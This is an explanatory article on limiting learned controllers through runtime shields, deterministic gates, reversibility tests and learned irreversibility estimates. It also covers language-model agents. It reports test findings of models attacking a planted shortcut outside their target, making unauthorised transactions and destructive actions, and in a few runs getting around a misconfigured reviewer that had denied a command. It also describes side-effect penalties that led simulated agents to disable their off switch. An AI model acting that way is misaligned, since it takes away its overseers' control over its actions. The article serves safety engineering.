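# Restricting the actions of learned controllers: reversibility, deterministic shields and runtime monitors

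## What does it mean to restrict the actions of a learned controller?

A controller is the part of a system that decides what the system does next. A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error instead of from rules written by an engineer. Such a model will sometimes choose badly. Restricting it means limiting which of its choices take effect, which engineers can do even when they cannot prevent every bad choice. The idea comes from the control of machines such as aircraft, and researchers now apply it to language models that operate software.

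### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. It receives the current state of the system it controls, called the plant, and picks an action, and the plant moves to a new state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) draws the ordinary loop as two boxes, controller and plant, and the guarded loop with a third box between them. The third box takes in the state and the controller's desired command and outputs the actual command, which differs from the desired one only when safety requires it.

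A learned controller can be very small. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone steered by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The network turns an estimate of the drone's position and motion into direct motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

An agent built on a large language model is a much larger controller in the same loop. It receives a goal in plain language, issues a tool call (a structured request, such as to run a command or make a payment), reads the result and issues the next call. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) explicitly treats the model as the controller, the software around it as the plant, and the tool calls as the actions.

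The usual mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state-action pair. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached that state. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many learned controllers, adds a reward for each state-action pair and trains the controller towards actions that collect the most reward over time.

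*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the definition with a delivery drone on a grid of cells. From cell 4A the drone chooses "north". With probability p it arrives in 4B, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into 5B, where there is a building. The same command would be harmless from a cell in open air, so the risk of an action depends on the state in which the drone takes it.

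For software agents, the hard part is deciding what the state contains. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard for agents that handle tasks like orders and refunds, separates whether a request is well-formed from whether it is permitted. Permission may depend on the records in the database, on an earlier authorisation, or on whether the agent already attempted the same operation. A state that leaves these out is not Markov, because two situations that look identical would have different consequences. Baheri and Wei compress the agent's whole transcript into a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access and whether an irreversible call has already run. Their guarantees assume that an engineer picked enough of these facts. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent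 receives only an observation based on the state. This seems closer to practice, since an agent that lists one folder has not seen the rest of the disk.

### Why testing cannot carry the whole burden

An alternative to restricting a controller is to test it until everyone trusts it. Commercial aviation shows how high the standard for that trust can be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance circular for large aircraft, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For each such failure, it sets an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less.

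In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a number by running the system until it failed. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with ten thousand units. The FAA's figure is per hour, which makes it ten times looser and shortens the 114 years to about eleven. Even then, the testers would have observed only one failure, too few for a confident estimate.

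That calculation concerned ordinary software, for which certifiers have another method. The FAA grants that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their states. It accepts "development assurance" instead, in which engineers write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This method is hard to apply to a neural network, because its weights do not correspond to requirements one by one and no one can list what it will do on new inputs. Researchers have made some progress in proving particular networks safe, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of learned controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees.

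Simulator tests of the racing drone predicted its typical performance better than its rare failures, which a safety case has to address. Bahnam and colleagues ran each of their networks 100 times in a simulator that randomly varied the drone's physical properties, and each network finished about 90% of its runs. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well because the simulator left out the errors that the drone's vision system made in flight.

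Tests of language models have the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of very hard hacking exercises in which the testers planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. Test results also do not automatically carry over to the next model, and Baheri and Wei point out that developers replace these controllers within months.

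### Three ways to restrict a controller

If a learned controller will always produce some wrong outputs, an engineer can limit what those outputs can do. One way is to restrict the kinds of action the controller may take, based mainly on whether anyone could undo them. For example, an agent might be able to move files to a recycling folder but not to erase the disk. An engineer can also leave certain decisions entirely to a deterministic component, which follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. For the decisions the controller keeps, a checking component can examine each action before it takes effect. Researchers call this component a shield if it uses a model of the system to block or replace unsafe actions. A check on a software agent's tool calls is called a gate.

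These measures overlap in practice. A bank uses all of them at once if it lets an agent prepare payments, leaves the release of large ones to a fixed approval rule, and checks every payee against a list.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that a checking component has the practical advantage of requiring no knowledge of the controller's internal workings. Developers can retrain or replace the model without verifying the component again, and it does not become harder to verify as the model grows.

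Every restriction also has a drawback. Baheri and Wei describe the limiting case, a shield whose only permitted action is to halt and hand over to a human. This reduces the risk to zero, but the agent never does any work. A useful restriction has to limit both misses, where it lets an unacceptable action through, and false blocks, where it stops an acceptable one.

### What the restriction protects

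Blocking unsafe actions requires a definition of "unsafe" that a machine can check. Most shields enforce safety properties, which are rules saying that something bad never happens. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, any violation of such a rule shows up in a finite sequence of events. "The drone never collides" is a safety property, and so is "every request gets an answer within five time units", since after five units without an answer the rule is broken for good. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet may still do so later. A checking component only has access to a finite past, so it can at most help indirectly with the drone's arrival, for example by forbidding a detour that would drain the battery.

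A safety check must also consider whether the system can avoid breaking a rule later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the *constraint set*, the set of states in which no safety rule is being broken. But it will reach the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second, and no brake can stop it in time. It has already left the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the available controls can keep every rule satisfied from then on.

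A stopping-distance calculation shows how much the two sets differ. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 100 miles per hour (147 feet per second), with braking as strong as gravity, which is generous for an ordinary car, that distance is about 334 feet. Two feet from the wall, the highest speed in the safe set is a little under 8 miles per hour. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance from 100 miles per hour doubles to 668 feet, so the safe set is smaller even though the wall and the rule are the same.

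The constraint set is the set of states x in which every safety function φᵢ(x) is at least zero; for the car, φ could be the distance to the wall. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once inside. Hobbs and colleagues define it relative to a particular control law, so a controller that brakes late has a different safe set from one that brakes early. The viability kernel is their term for the largest set that any allowable control could maintain. A checking component that compares the present state only with the constraint set will intervene when the car reaches the wall, too late to prevent a collision. It has to use the safe set instead, and computing that set is a large part of the difficulty in building shields.

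### Blocking and penalising

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish blocking unsafe actions while the system runs from training the model to avoid them. Training can shape the reward to punish unsafe actions, or add a separate cost that must stay under a limit. They argue that only blocking comes with a formal guarantee.

Training maximises expected reward, which can favour an unsafe action. Suppose an agent gets +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into lava, and each extra step reduces the value of the goal by 1%. A short path with a 1% chance of lava is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A safe path that takes three more steps is worth 0.99³, or about 0.97, so an agent that has learned its task perfectly takes the risk. Raising the penalty to −100 makes the safe path better in this case, but the short path is still worth more whenever its chance of lava is below about 0.03%, and any finite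 penalty leaves some risk small enough to be worth taking.

Experiments support this, at least on small grids. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with just these rewards of +1 and −1. The agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Other agents had a shield that removed any action whose risk exceeded 1% or, in a stricter version, 0.1%. These agents had only a few accidents, which could still happen because a shield with a threshold above zero allows that much risk by design. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a common family of methods that constrain a separate cost is prone to violations and oscillation in practice, though it proposes a better penalty rather than a block on actions.

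In language models, too, training can make unsafe actions much less frequent without ruling them out. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, among many other measures. In workplace tests designed to provoke mistakes, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. When OpenAI also gave Astra a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%. These are not rates from ordinary use. The model may still fail to follow a written policy, whereas a payment system that refuses any transfer without a recorded approval does not depend on the model's compliance.

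Baheri and Wei formalize the distinction between proposing an action and executing it. Their shield constrains only the calls that the software executes, so a blocked proposal changes nothing in the environment. The model may propose the same action again, though in one of their set-ups the fourth refusal in a row ends the task. Their bound on risk holds for every controller behind the shield, even one that tries to cause harm, provided that the description of the environment is correct and every action passes through the shield. The last condition can fail. OpenAI tested how models react when a second model, acting as reviewer, has denied them a command, and in 0.3% of runs GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the reviewer to get around it.

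### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can reproduce a failure and an inspector can trace a decision back to a rule. This does not guarantee that the component is reliable. A neural network with fixed weights can also return identical outputs for identical inputs, but people can read the component's rules and use them to reason about cases that nobody has tried.

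None of this makes the rules correct. Butler and Finelli observe that software does not wear out as hardware does; its faults are present from the start and appear when an input triggers them. A braking rule that assumes a dry road, for example, will brake too late on every wet one. Shields have the same weakness because they rely on models that can be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it, and that no shield can ensure that a camera has recognised an obstacle correctly.

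Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years of testing applies to a deterministic guard as much as to the network it guards. The guard's advantage is that it is smaller. It only has to decide whether an action keeps the system within the safe set, not fly the drone fast or finish the customer's task, and Hobbs and colleagues expect this to make it generally easier to verify than a controller built for performance. The FAA likewise accepts that exhaustive tests and direct inspection may still be appropriate for simple systems with a limited number of functions. There is much less reason to have a guard that has grown too complex to fit that description.

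## When does an action count as reversible?

Limiting a controller to reversible actions requires a test for reversibility. The most precise tests come from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planner works from a written model, which lists the variables that make up a state. For each action, the model gives a precondition (what must hold before the action can run) and an effect (which variables change, and to what). An action is reversible if, after it runs, other actions in the model can restore every variable to its earlier value.

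### Inverse actions and reverse plans

The simplest case is a pair of actions that cancel out, such as loading a package onto a truck and unloading it. In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber define an action A′ as a reverse of action A if, whenever A leads from a state S to a state S′, running A′ in S′ always leads back to S. In their example, an agent can throw a block with poor aim or carry it reliably. Carrying the block back to its starting place reverses a throw, wherever the block landed, but throwing it back does not, because it might land anywhere.

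Undoing an action often takes a sequence of actions, called a reverse plan. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) describes a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. The truck cannot turn round, but it can return in two steps if there are roads from B to C and from C to A. A reverse plan can also be shorter than the sequence it undoes. If the block-moving agent throws, carries, throws and again carries the same block, a single carry puts it back.

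In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) state the general problem as finding a sequence of actions that returns an agent to the state it was in just before it executed a given sequence. Sequences that cannot be undone this way are "committed choices". In *On Reversing Actions*, they explain that this problem differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown. Someone planning a delivery knows where the truck has to end up, whereas a reverse plan written in advance must restore whatever state the truck was in.

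### From which states, and by how many plans?

Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from running action a in state s. The action is reversible in s if some sequence of actions π leads back to s, so that γ(γ(s, a), π) = s. An action is *universally* reversible if it is reversible in every state where it can run. It is *uniformly* reversible over a set of states if the same sequence reverses it in all of them. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced uniform reversibility as part of a general framework.

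An action can be universally reversible without being uniformly reversible. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B. A switch elsewhere determines whether the agent can return directly to A or must go through C. The agent can always return to A, but no fixed sequence of actions works for both positions of the switch. It needs a *policy*, a rule that chooses the action according to the state.

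For restricting a controller, the most convenient actions are both universally and uniformly reversible, because an engineer can check each one once and attach a single undo procedure to it. Chrpa and colleagues proved that, apart from some technical cases, an action meets this demanding condition only if it has a reverse plan that involves only variables in the action's own precondition. A plan that needed another variable to have a particular value would fail wherever that variable had a different one, and a plan that set another variable would leave it wrong in some of the states the plan was meant to restore.

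Overwriting causes a similar problem. If a program saves a new version of a file without checking what the old one contained, many different earlier states lead to the same new state, and no fixed plan can restore the right one every time. Restoring a backup works only in states where an up-to-date backup exists. Chrpa and colleagues call an action φ-reversible if it is reversible in the states that satisfy a condition φ. Here φ is "a current backup exists", which a gate could check before allowing the save.

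Checking reversibility can take a lot of computation. Morak and colleagues showed that, if the reverse plan can be any length, the check is at least as hard as planning itself, and no known planning method is fast in every case. Actions that come from a template, such as "load package p onto truck t", can need less checking. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues prove in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026) that if one instance of a template is universally and uniformly reversible, all instances are. An engineer who has verified this for loading one package onto one truck does not have to check the other packages and trucks.

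### When outcomes are uncertain

Every action so far, except the badly aimed throw, has had one known result. Med and colleagues extended the definitions to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is *weakly* reversible if every outcome leaves some chance of getting back. It is *strongly* reversible if a policy guarantees the return.

In their main example, an action called "vent" opens both the door and the window of a room. Closing the window may break the pane, and no action in the model can mend it, so venting is only weakly reversible. They then add a second way of closing the window that cannot break the pane but works only when the door is shut. A policy can then close the door first, trying again if it fails to shut, and close the window safely. If both were shut at the start, venting is now strongly reversible, although the action itself has not changed.

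Weak reversibility is easy to satisfy because an action can qualify even if undoing it takes luck. Med and colleagues mention a bowling alley where a machine sets all the pins upright. A lucky ball could knock down exactly the pins that were down before, so the reset is weakly reversible. An engineer who used weak reversibility as a safety test would be relying on that kind of luck.

The guarantee in strong reversibility also depends on fairness, the assumption that each possible outcome of an action has a nonzero chance of occurring whenever the action runs. Someone who keeps tossing a coin, for example, will eventually get heads. Fairness is much less plausible for faults that repeat. If a server rejects a restore command because the agent lacks permission, it will reject every retry too. Under a model that lists "succeeds" and "fails" as the command's two outcomes, the action it is meant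 to undo would still count as strongly reversible.

### A set probability of getting back

A definition of reversibility can also require a minimum probability of return, which is stricter than requiring some chance and weaker than requiring a guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied robots that learn by trial and error. Most exploration methods at the time assumed that the environment was *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again by itself after a crash. Requiring a guaranteed return would be too strict, because almost any flight carries a small risk of a crash.

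They therefore let the user choose a safety level δ. Suppose someone recalls the robot at time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings it from S_T to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how its environment works.

The return policy has to be the same whatever the environment turns out to be. Moldovan and Abbeel explain why with two equally likely maps. The way home runs through U on one map and through L on the other. A way home exists on both, but a robot that doesn't know which map is right may choose the wrong route.

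They also argue that safety is a property of policies and can't be reduced to a list of safe actions, because the risk depends on how often the robot takes an action. Suppose a certain move has a 1% chance of cutting off the way home. After 22 such moves, the chance of getting home is 0.99²², or about 0.802, which satisfies δ = 0.8. After 23 it is about 0.794, which is too low, but a gate that checks each move separately would still approve every move.

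Moldovan and Abbeel tested the idea on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave, and an unrestricted explorer soon did. Each explorer's score was the amount by which it reduced the uncertainty in its height map. The unrestricted explorer scored 3,214, compared with 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. Even the strict setting more than doubled the score, because the unrestricted rover learned nothing more once it was stuck. The highest score came with a much weaker guarantee, since a level of 0.70 permits up to a 30% chance of not getting home.

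Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. This makes its risk estimates conservative. In one small grid, the true chance of being cut off was one in five, and the algorithm's estimate was twice that.

### What undoing costs

Even when an action can be undone, undoing it may take more resources than are available. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give every action a positive cost and ask whether its effects can be undone within a budget k. An action is k-bounded weakly reversible if, after each outcome, the lowest-cost successful way back costs at most k. It is k-bounded strongly reversible if some policy guarantees the return and costs at most k in the worst case.

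Their example is an agent that shops online. Returning a delivered item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart may fail because the item has just become unavailable, and the agent then has to search again. The table shows the lowest-cost way back from each outcome.

| Action | Outcome | Way back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Item is in the cart | Remove it | 1 |
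| Add to cart | Item has become unavailable | Search again | 1 |
| Place order | Order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add | 3 |
| Place order | Order has shipped | Return, search, add | 12 |

Adding an item is strongly reversible with a budget of 1, because removing and searching always work in this model. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12, the larger of its two figures. It has no finite strong budget, because the last step in reversing it is adding the item to the cart again, which can fail. Each failure requires another search and another attempt, so the total for a shipped order after n failures is 12 + 2n. Under fairness the agent will eventually succeed, but n has no upper limit.

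Canonaco and colleagues propose using such budgets to decide when an agent needs human approval. With a limit of 5, for instance, the shopping agent could fill the cart alone but would have to get approval before ordering.

An undo cost with no finite bound can still have a modest average. If one attempt in five fails, the agent fails 0.25 times on average before succeeding, and the mean cost of undoing a shipped order is 12.5. The planning models contain no probabilities, so they represent this case the same way as one where nearly every attempt fails. The cost is unbounded only because the item must go back in the cart. A buyer who only wants the order gone can stop after cancelling, at a cost of 1, or after returning the item, at a cost of 10.

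The authors then applied their method to 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, with every action costing 1. They found a weak way back for 900 actions. Of these, 383 also had a strong way back with a finite budget, which never exceeded 2. Another 506 had a guaranteed return with no upper limit on its cost, at least within the restricted set of reverse plans that the method searches. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem about air travel, so the benchmarks are weak evidence of how common such actions are in general. Med and colleagues had classed the air-travel actions simply as strongly reversible.

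The method proved 158 actions irreversible and left 813, or 43%, undecided. Its tests can prove an action reversible or irreversible but often do neither, partly because the search covers only variables in the action's precondition. In a problem about stacking blocks, 185 of 190 actions were left undecided. The slowest type of check averaged about four seconds per action on a laptop, so speed was not the obstacle. A gate built on this method would have to treat undecided actions as irreversible, and would presumably block many harmless ones.

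### Which variables, whose actions and how much time?

Under all of these definitions, whether an action is reversible depends on the model. In Chrpa and colleagues' truck example, driving from A to B is universally and uniformly reversible by way of C if the model records only where the truck is. If it also records whether each parking place is free, the same drive no longer qualifies, because another truck may be parked at C. Adding fuel as a variable would make every drive irreversible unless the truck can refuel, and a model that included the clock would have no reversible actions. Someone has to choose which differences matter, and omitting an important one makes an irreversible action look safe.

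Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on who can undo it. The broken window cannot be repaired in the model because the model contains no glazier. A crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own, but a technician may be able to rebuild it. For a software agent, the only actions that count towards reversibility are those that the agent, or a person who has agreed to step in, has permission to take. A database administrator may be able to restore a deleted table, but this is little help if nobody has told them it is missing.

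Time is harder to fit into these models, because in the basic versions nothing changes unless the agent acts. A real order moves from "not shipped" to "shipped" while the agent does nothing, which raises the cost of undoing it from 3 to 12. Once the shop's return period ends, undoing it may be impossible. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their condition that requires the return to be possible within a fixed number of steps, but even this doesn't account for the time it takes to notice a mistake. Eiter and colleagues describe a shopper who picks up the wrong, more expensive milk and discovers at the till that there isn't enough money to pay. The shopper could easily have put the milk back before then, but had no reason to.

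If no one has written a model of the environment, a controller may have to estimate from experience which actions are reversible. Designers of software tools often use a rougher classification, with a separate class for actions that can be compensated for afterward, such as a charge that can be refunded.

### Reversibility and severity

Canonaco and colleagues call an action that can be undone within a small budget "much less consequential", which is true only if the action does little harm before it is undone. Their budget measures the effort needed to undo the action and leaves out the damage done in the meantime. An agent that switches off a district's heating can switch it on again with one command, so the action has a budget of 1 even if the houses were cold all night.

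A more complete model would solve part of this problem. If pipes burst during the night, a model that included the pipes would show that switching the heating back on does not restore the original state. But no list of variables would capture the discomfort of people who were cold for a night and then recovered. Reversibility compares the state before the action with the state after it is undone, so harm that begins and ends between the two does not count.

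Safety properties account for temporary harm. If the rule is that the indoor temperature never falls below 15 degrees, one hour below that limit permanently violates it, even if the house warms up again. A shield that enforces the rule would therefore block a heating shutdown that a reversibility test would allow.

Many irreversible actions hardly matter, such as printing a page or sending a colleague a message about where lunch is. A gate that required human approval for every irreversible action would stop the agent constantly, and users might start approving requests without reading them.

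A later experiment with a simulated Mars rover supports treating the two requirements separately. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared a method that required both safe moves and a safe way back with versions that each lacked one of these requirements. The version without a guaranteed way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The version without the safety requirement still checked that it could return, but the check ruled nothing out because its model treated every place as reachable. The full method explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach, without trying to enter the crater.

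## Can a controller learn from experience which actions are irreversible?

A controller without a written model of its environment can use records of earlier behaviour to estimate whether an action is reversible. Researchers have tried several kinds of record and had good results in small simulations, but none of these estimates can guarantee that an action is safe.

### Learning which state came first

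When an event cannot be undone, the states before and after it tend to appear in only one order. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. Every recording shows the glass on the table and then on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back up, so recordings of a ball contain both orders.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, built a training method on this difference. A program picks two observations from the same recording of an agent's behaviour, no more than a set number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that they are in the right order. The timestamps provide the correct order, so nobody has to label actions as reversible or irreversible. If the estimated probability that one observation comes before the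 other is close to 1, above a threshold the engineer chooses, the method treats the step between them as irreversible. A probability near 0.5 means that both orders are common, as with the ball.

The method can influence an agent in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step looks irreversible, so the agent may still take the step if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) uses a second network to score each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the score is below a threshold β, RAC rejects the action and keeps drawing new ones from the agent's policy until one passes. RAC blocks actions as a shield does, but it relies on a learned estimate instead of a verified model.

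### What temporal order proves

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the recorded agent ever returns to state s after taking action a there. Let the order score φ̄(s, a) be the probability that s comes after the state that a leads to, given that both appear in a recording. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ ≥ φ/2. If the score is 0.05, this agent's chance of returning is at most 0.1.

A different agent might know a better way back. The proof covers all possible agents only if the recorded agent takes every action in every state with at least some probability ρ. An action that is reversible within K steps must then score at least ρᴷ/2. For an agent that chooses at random among four actions, ρ is 0.25, so an action that can be undone in two steps scores at least 0.03. But one puzzle position in the paper takes at least 17 moves to undo. For K = 17, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion, and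 no realistic amount of data could show that a score is lower than that.

The inequality also works in only one direction, so a high score does not show that a return is likely. Suppose a robot starts every run at the bottom of a slope, climbs it in one run out of 100, and hardly ever slides back down. Almost every recording that contains both places shows the bottom first, so sliding down gets a score close to 1, even though the robot has only a 1% chance of climbing up again. The theorem limits false blocks but not missed irreversible actions, which are usually the more dangerous error.

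### Results in small environments

The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the order classifier on 100,000 recordings of random play and added the RAE penalty to a standard learning agent. The agent learned faster and consistently solved all 1,000 levels. According to Ferret, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but about half of the levels require at least one. A strict block on irreversible actions would make those levels unsolvable, so a penalty suits this game better.

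RAC did best at balancing a pole on a moving cart. With β = 0.4, it filtered out enough bad actions that an agent choosing at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents without the filter reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The classifier had learned from 100,000 random attempts. These lasted 20 steps on average, out of a possible 200, so nearly all of them must have ended in failure.

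The right threshold depends on the environment. In another test, an agent moved at random on a grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The table shows how many steps it survived on average, out of 250.

| Chance of a gust per step | No filter | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 18.7 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 85.8 | 238.6 |
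| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 152.2 | 250 |

An engineer who tuned the filter in still air could choose a β of 0.1, which hardly helps in wind. Setting β high everywhere would not work either, because an agent that had to cross a lawn without spoiling the grass never reached its goal with β above 0.4.

### Practising the way back

An agent can also learn to return to its starting state by practising. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to reset the scene afterwards. Before each task action runs, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go after that action. If the estimate is too low, the program discards the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, the estimate is the probability that a reset would succeed. Moldovan and Abbeel also set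 a minimum for a probability of this kind, but computed it from a model.

In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent needed half as many manual resets as with standard training and earned the same reward. Value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the researchers usually trained 20 networks and aborted if any of them gave a low value. They acknowledge that the agent still cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

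In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent stops and asks a human supervisor for a reset when a classifier estimates that the probability of its current state being reversible is below 0.5. The supervisor then labels states from the latest recording. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck until someone resets it, so each recording has at most one point where it got stuck. A binary search can find that point with about 17 labels in a recording of 100,000 steps.

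In two simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps and far fewer than *Leave no Trace* or RAE needed. If the agent first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may not recognise the problem, which would delay the request for help. The agent learned better if it moved at random for a while after the classifier judged it stuck, because this produced more examples of irreversible states. Such random movement is harmless in a simulated maze but could be expensive on a real machine.

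Some form of help is necessary in theory too. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot learn which action is better without risking the bad one. They prove that an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state also applies to similar states.

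The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions, n, increases. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Leaving out constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although the number that matter may be much smaller.

### Recording returns and rolling back

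*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the order classifier with a record of whether the agent returns to earlier states. An action scores 1 if the agent returns within K steps to the state it was in before the action, and 0 otherwise. A running average of these scores estimates the action's reversibility, and the agent is penalized when the estimate is low. A separate rollback rule returns the agent to its previous state whenever an action turns out much worse than expected.

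The paper tests the method on two standard grid games, with 100,000 episodes of each. In the cliff game, rollback reduced falls from 2.2 per episode to 0.004 without the reversibility estimate, while the estimate without rollback increased them to 2.4. The paper attributes this result to the frequent resets in these games. In the cliff game, a reset can make a fall look reversible. A fall sends the agent back to the start, which is two steps from the square above the first stretch of cliff. With K = 2, an agent that falls from that square and walks straight back is recorded as having reversed the fall, even though it lost 100 points.

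The rollback result is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent apparently kept trying illegal moves and the simulator kept erasing them. In the second game, a taxi simulation, the ordinary agent made about 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode. The full method cut these to 0.07 but used about 111 rollbacks per episode. Rollback needs a saved state to restore, which a database may have but a robot arm that has dropped a glass does not.

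### Penalising lost options

An agent may be able to get home and still have destroyed things that other people wanted to keep. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore penalise an agent for closing off states it could otherwise have reached. They compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

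d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if x is reachable and 0 if not.

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states if nothing else is counted. Breaking one vase leaves four of them reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one, so the penalty is 0.875. A penalty based only on whether the original state was still reachable would be at its maximum in both cases, and an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

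The choice of baseline can create new problems. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world without the agent's actions, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from a belt and then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems. This baseline fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for any damage that the crash would have caused.

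In another test, some versions of the penalty led the agent to disable its off switch. These versions penalised only lost options, and staying switched on presumably kept more options open. Krakovna and colleagues also note that the exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only on small grids, and that they used a simulator to work out the baseline.

### Larger tests since 2025

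Recent work on real robots has mostly tested resetting and recovery, not detecting irreversible actions in advance. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained a reset policy on about 100 demonstrations to restore a scene after each trial. Their system ran about 500 trials a day and called a person about three times. The scenes were fixed, and a boundary kept the arm inside a safe area.

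Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that restoring a scene from an arbitrary failure can be harder than the original task. Instead of resetting the scene, their robot chooses a next task that the current scene allows. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 15 attempts, compared with about once every 170 for *AutoEval*. The setups differ too much for a strict comparison, but both needed a person on call.

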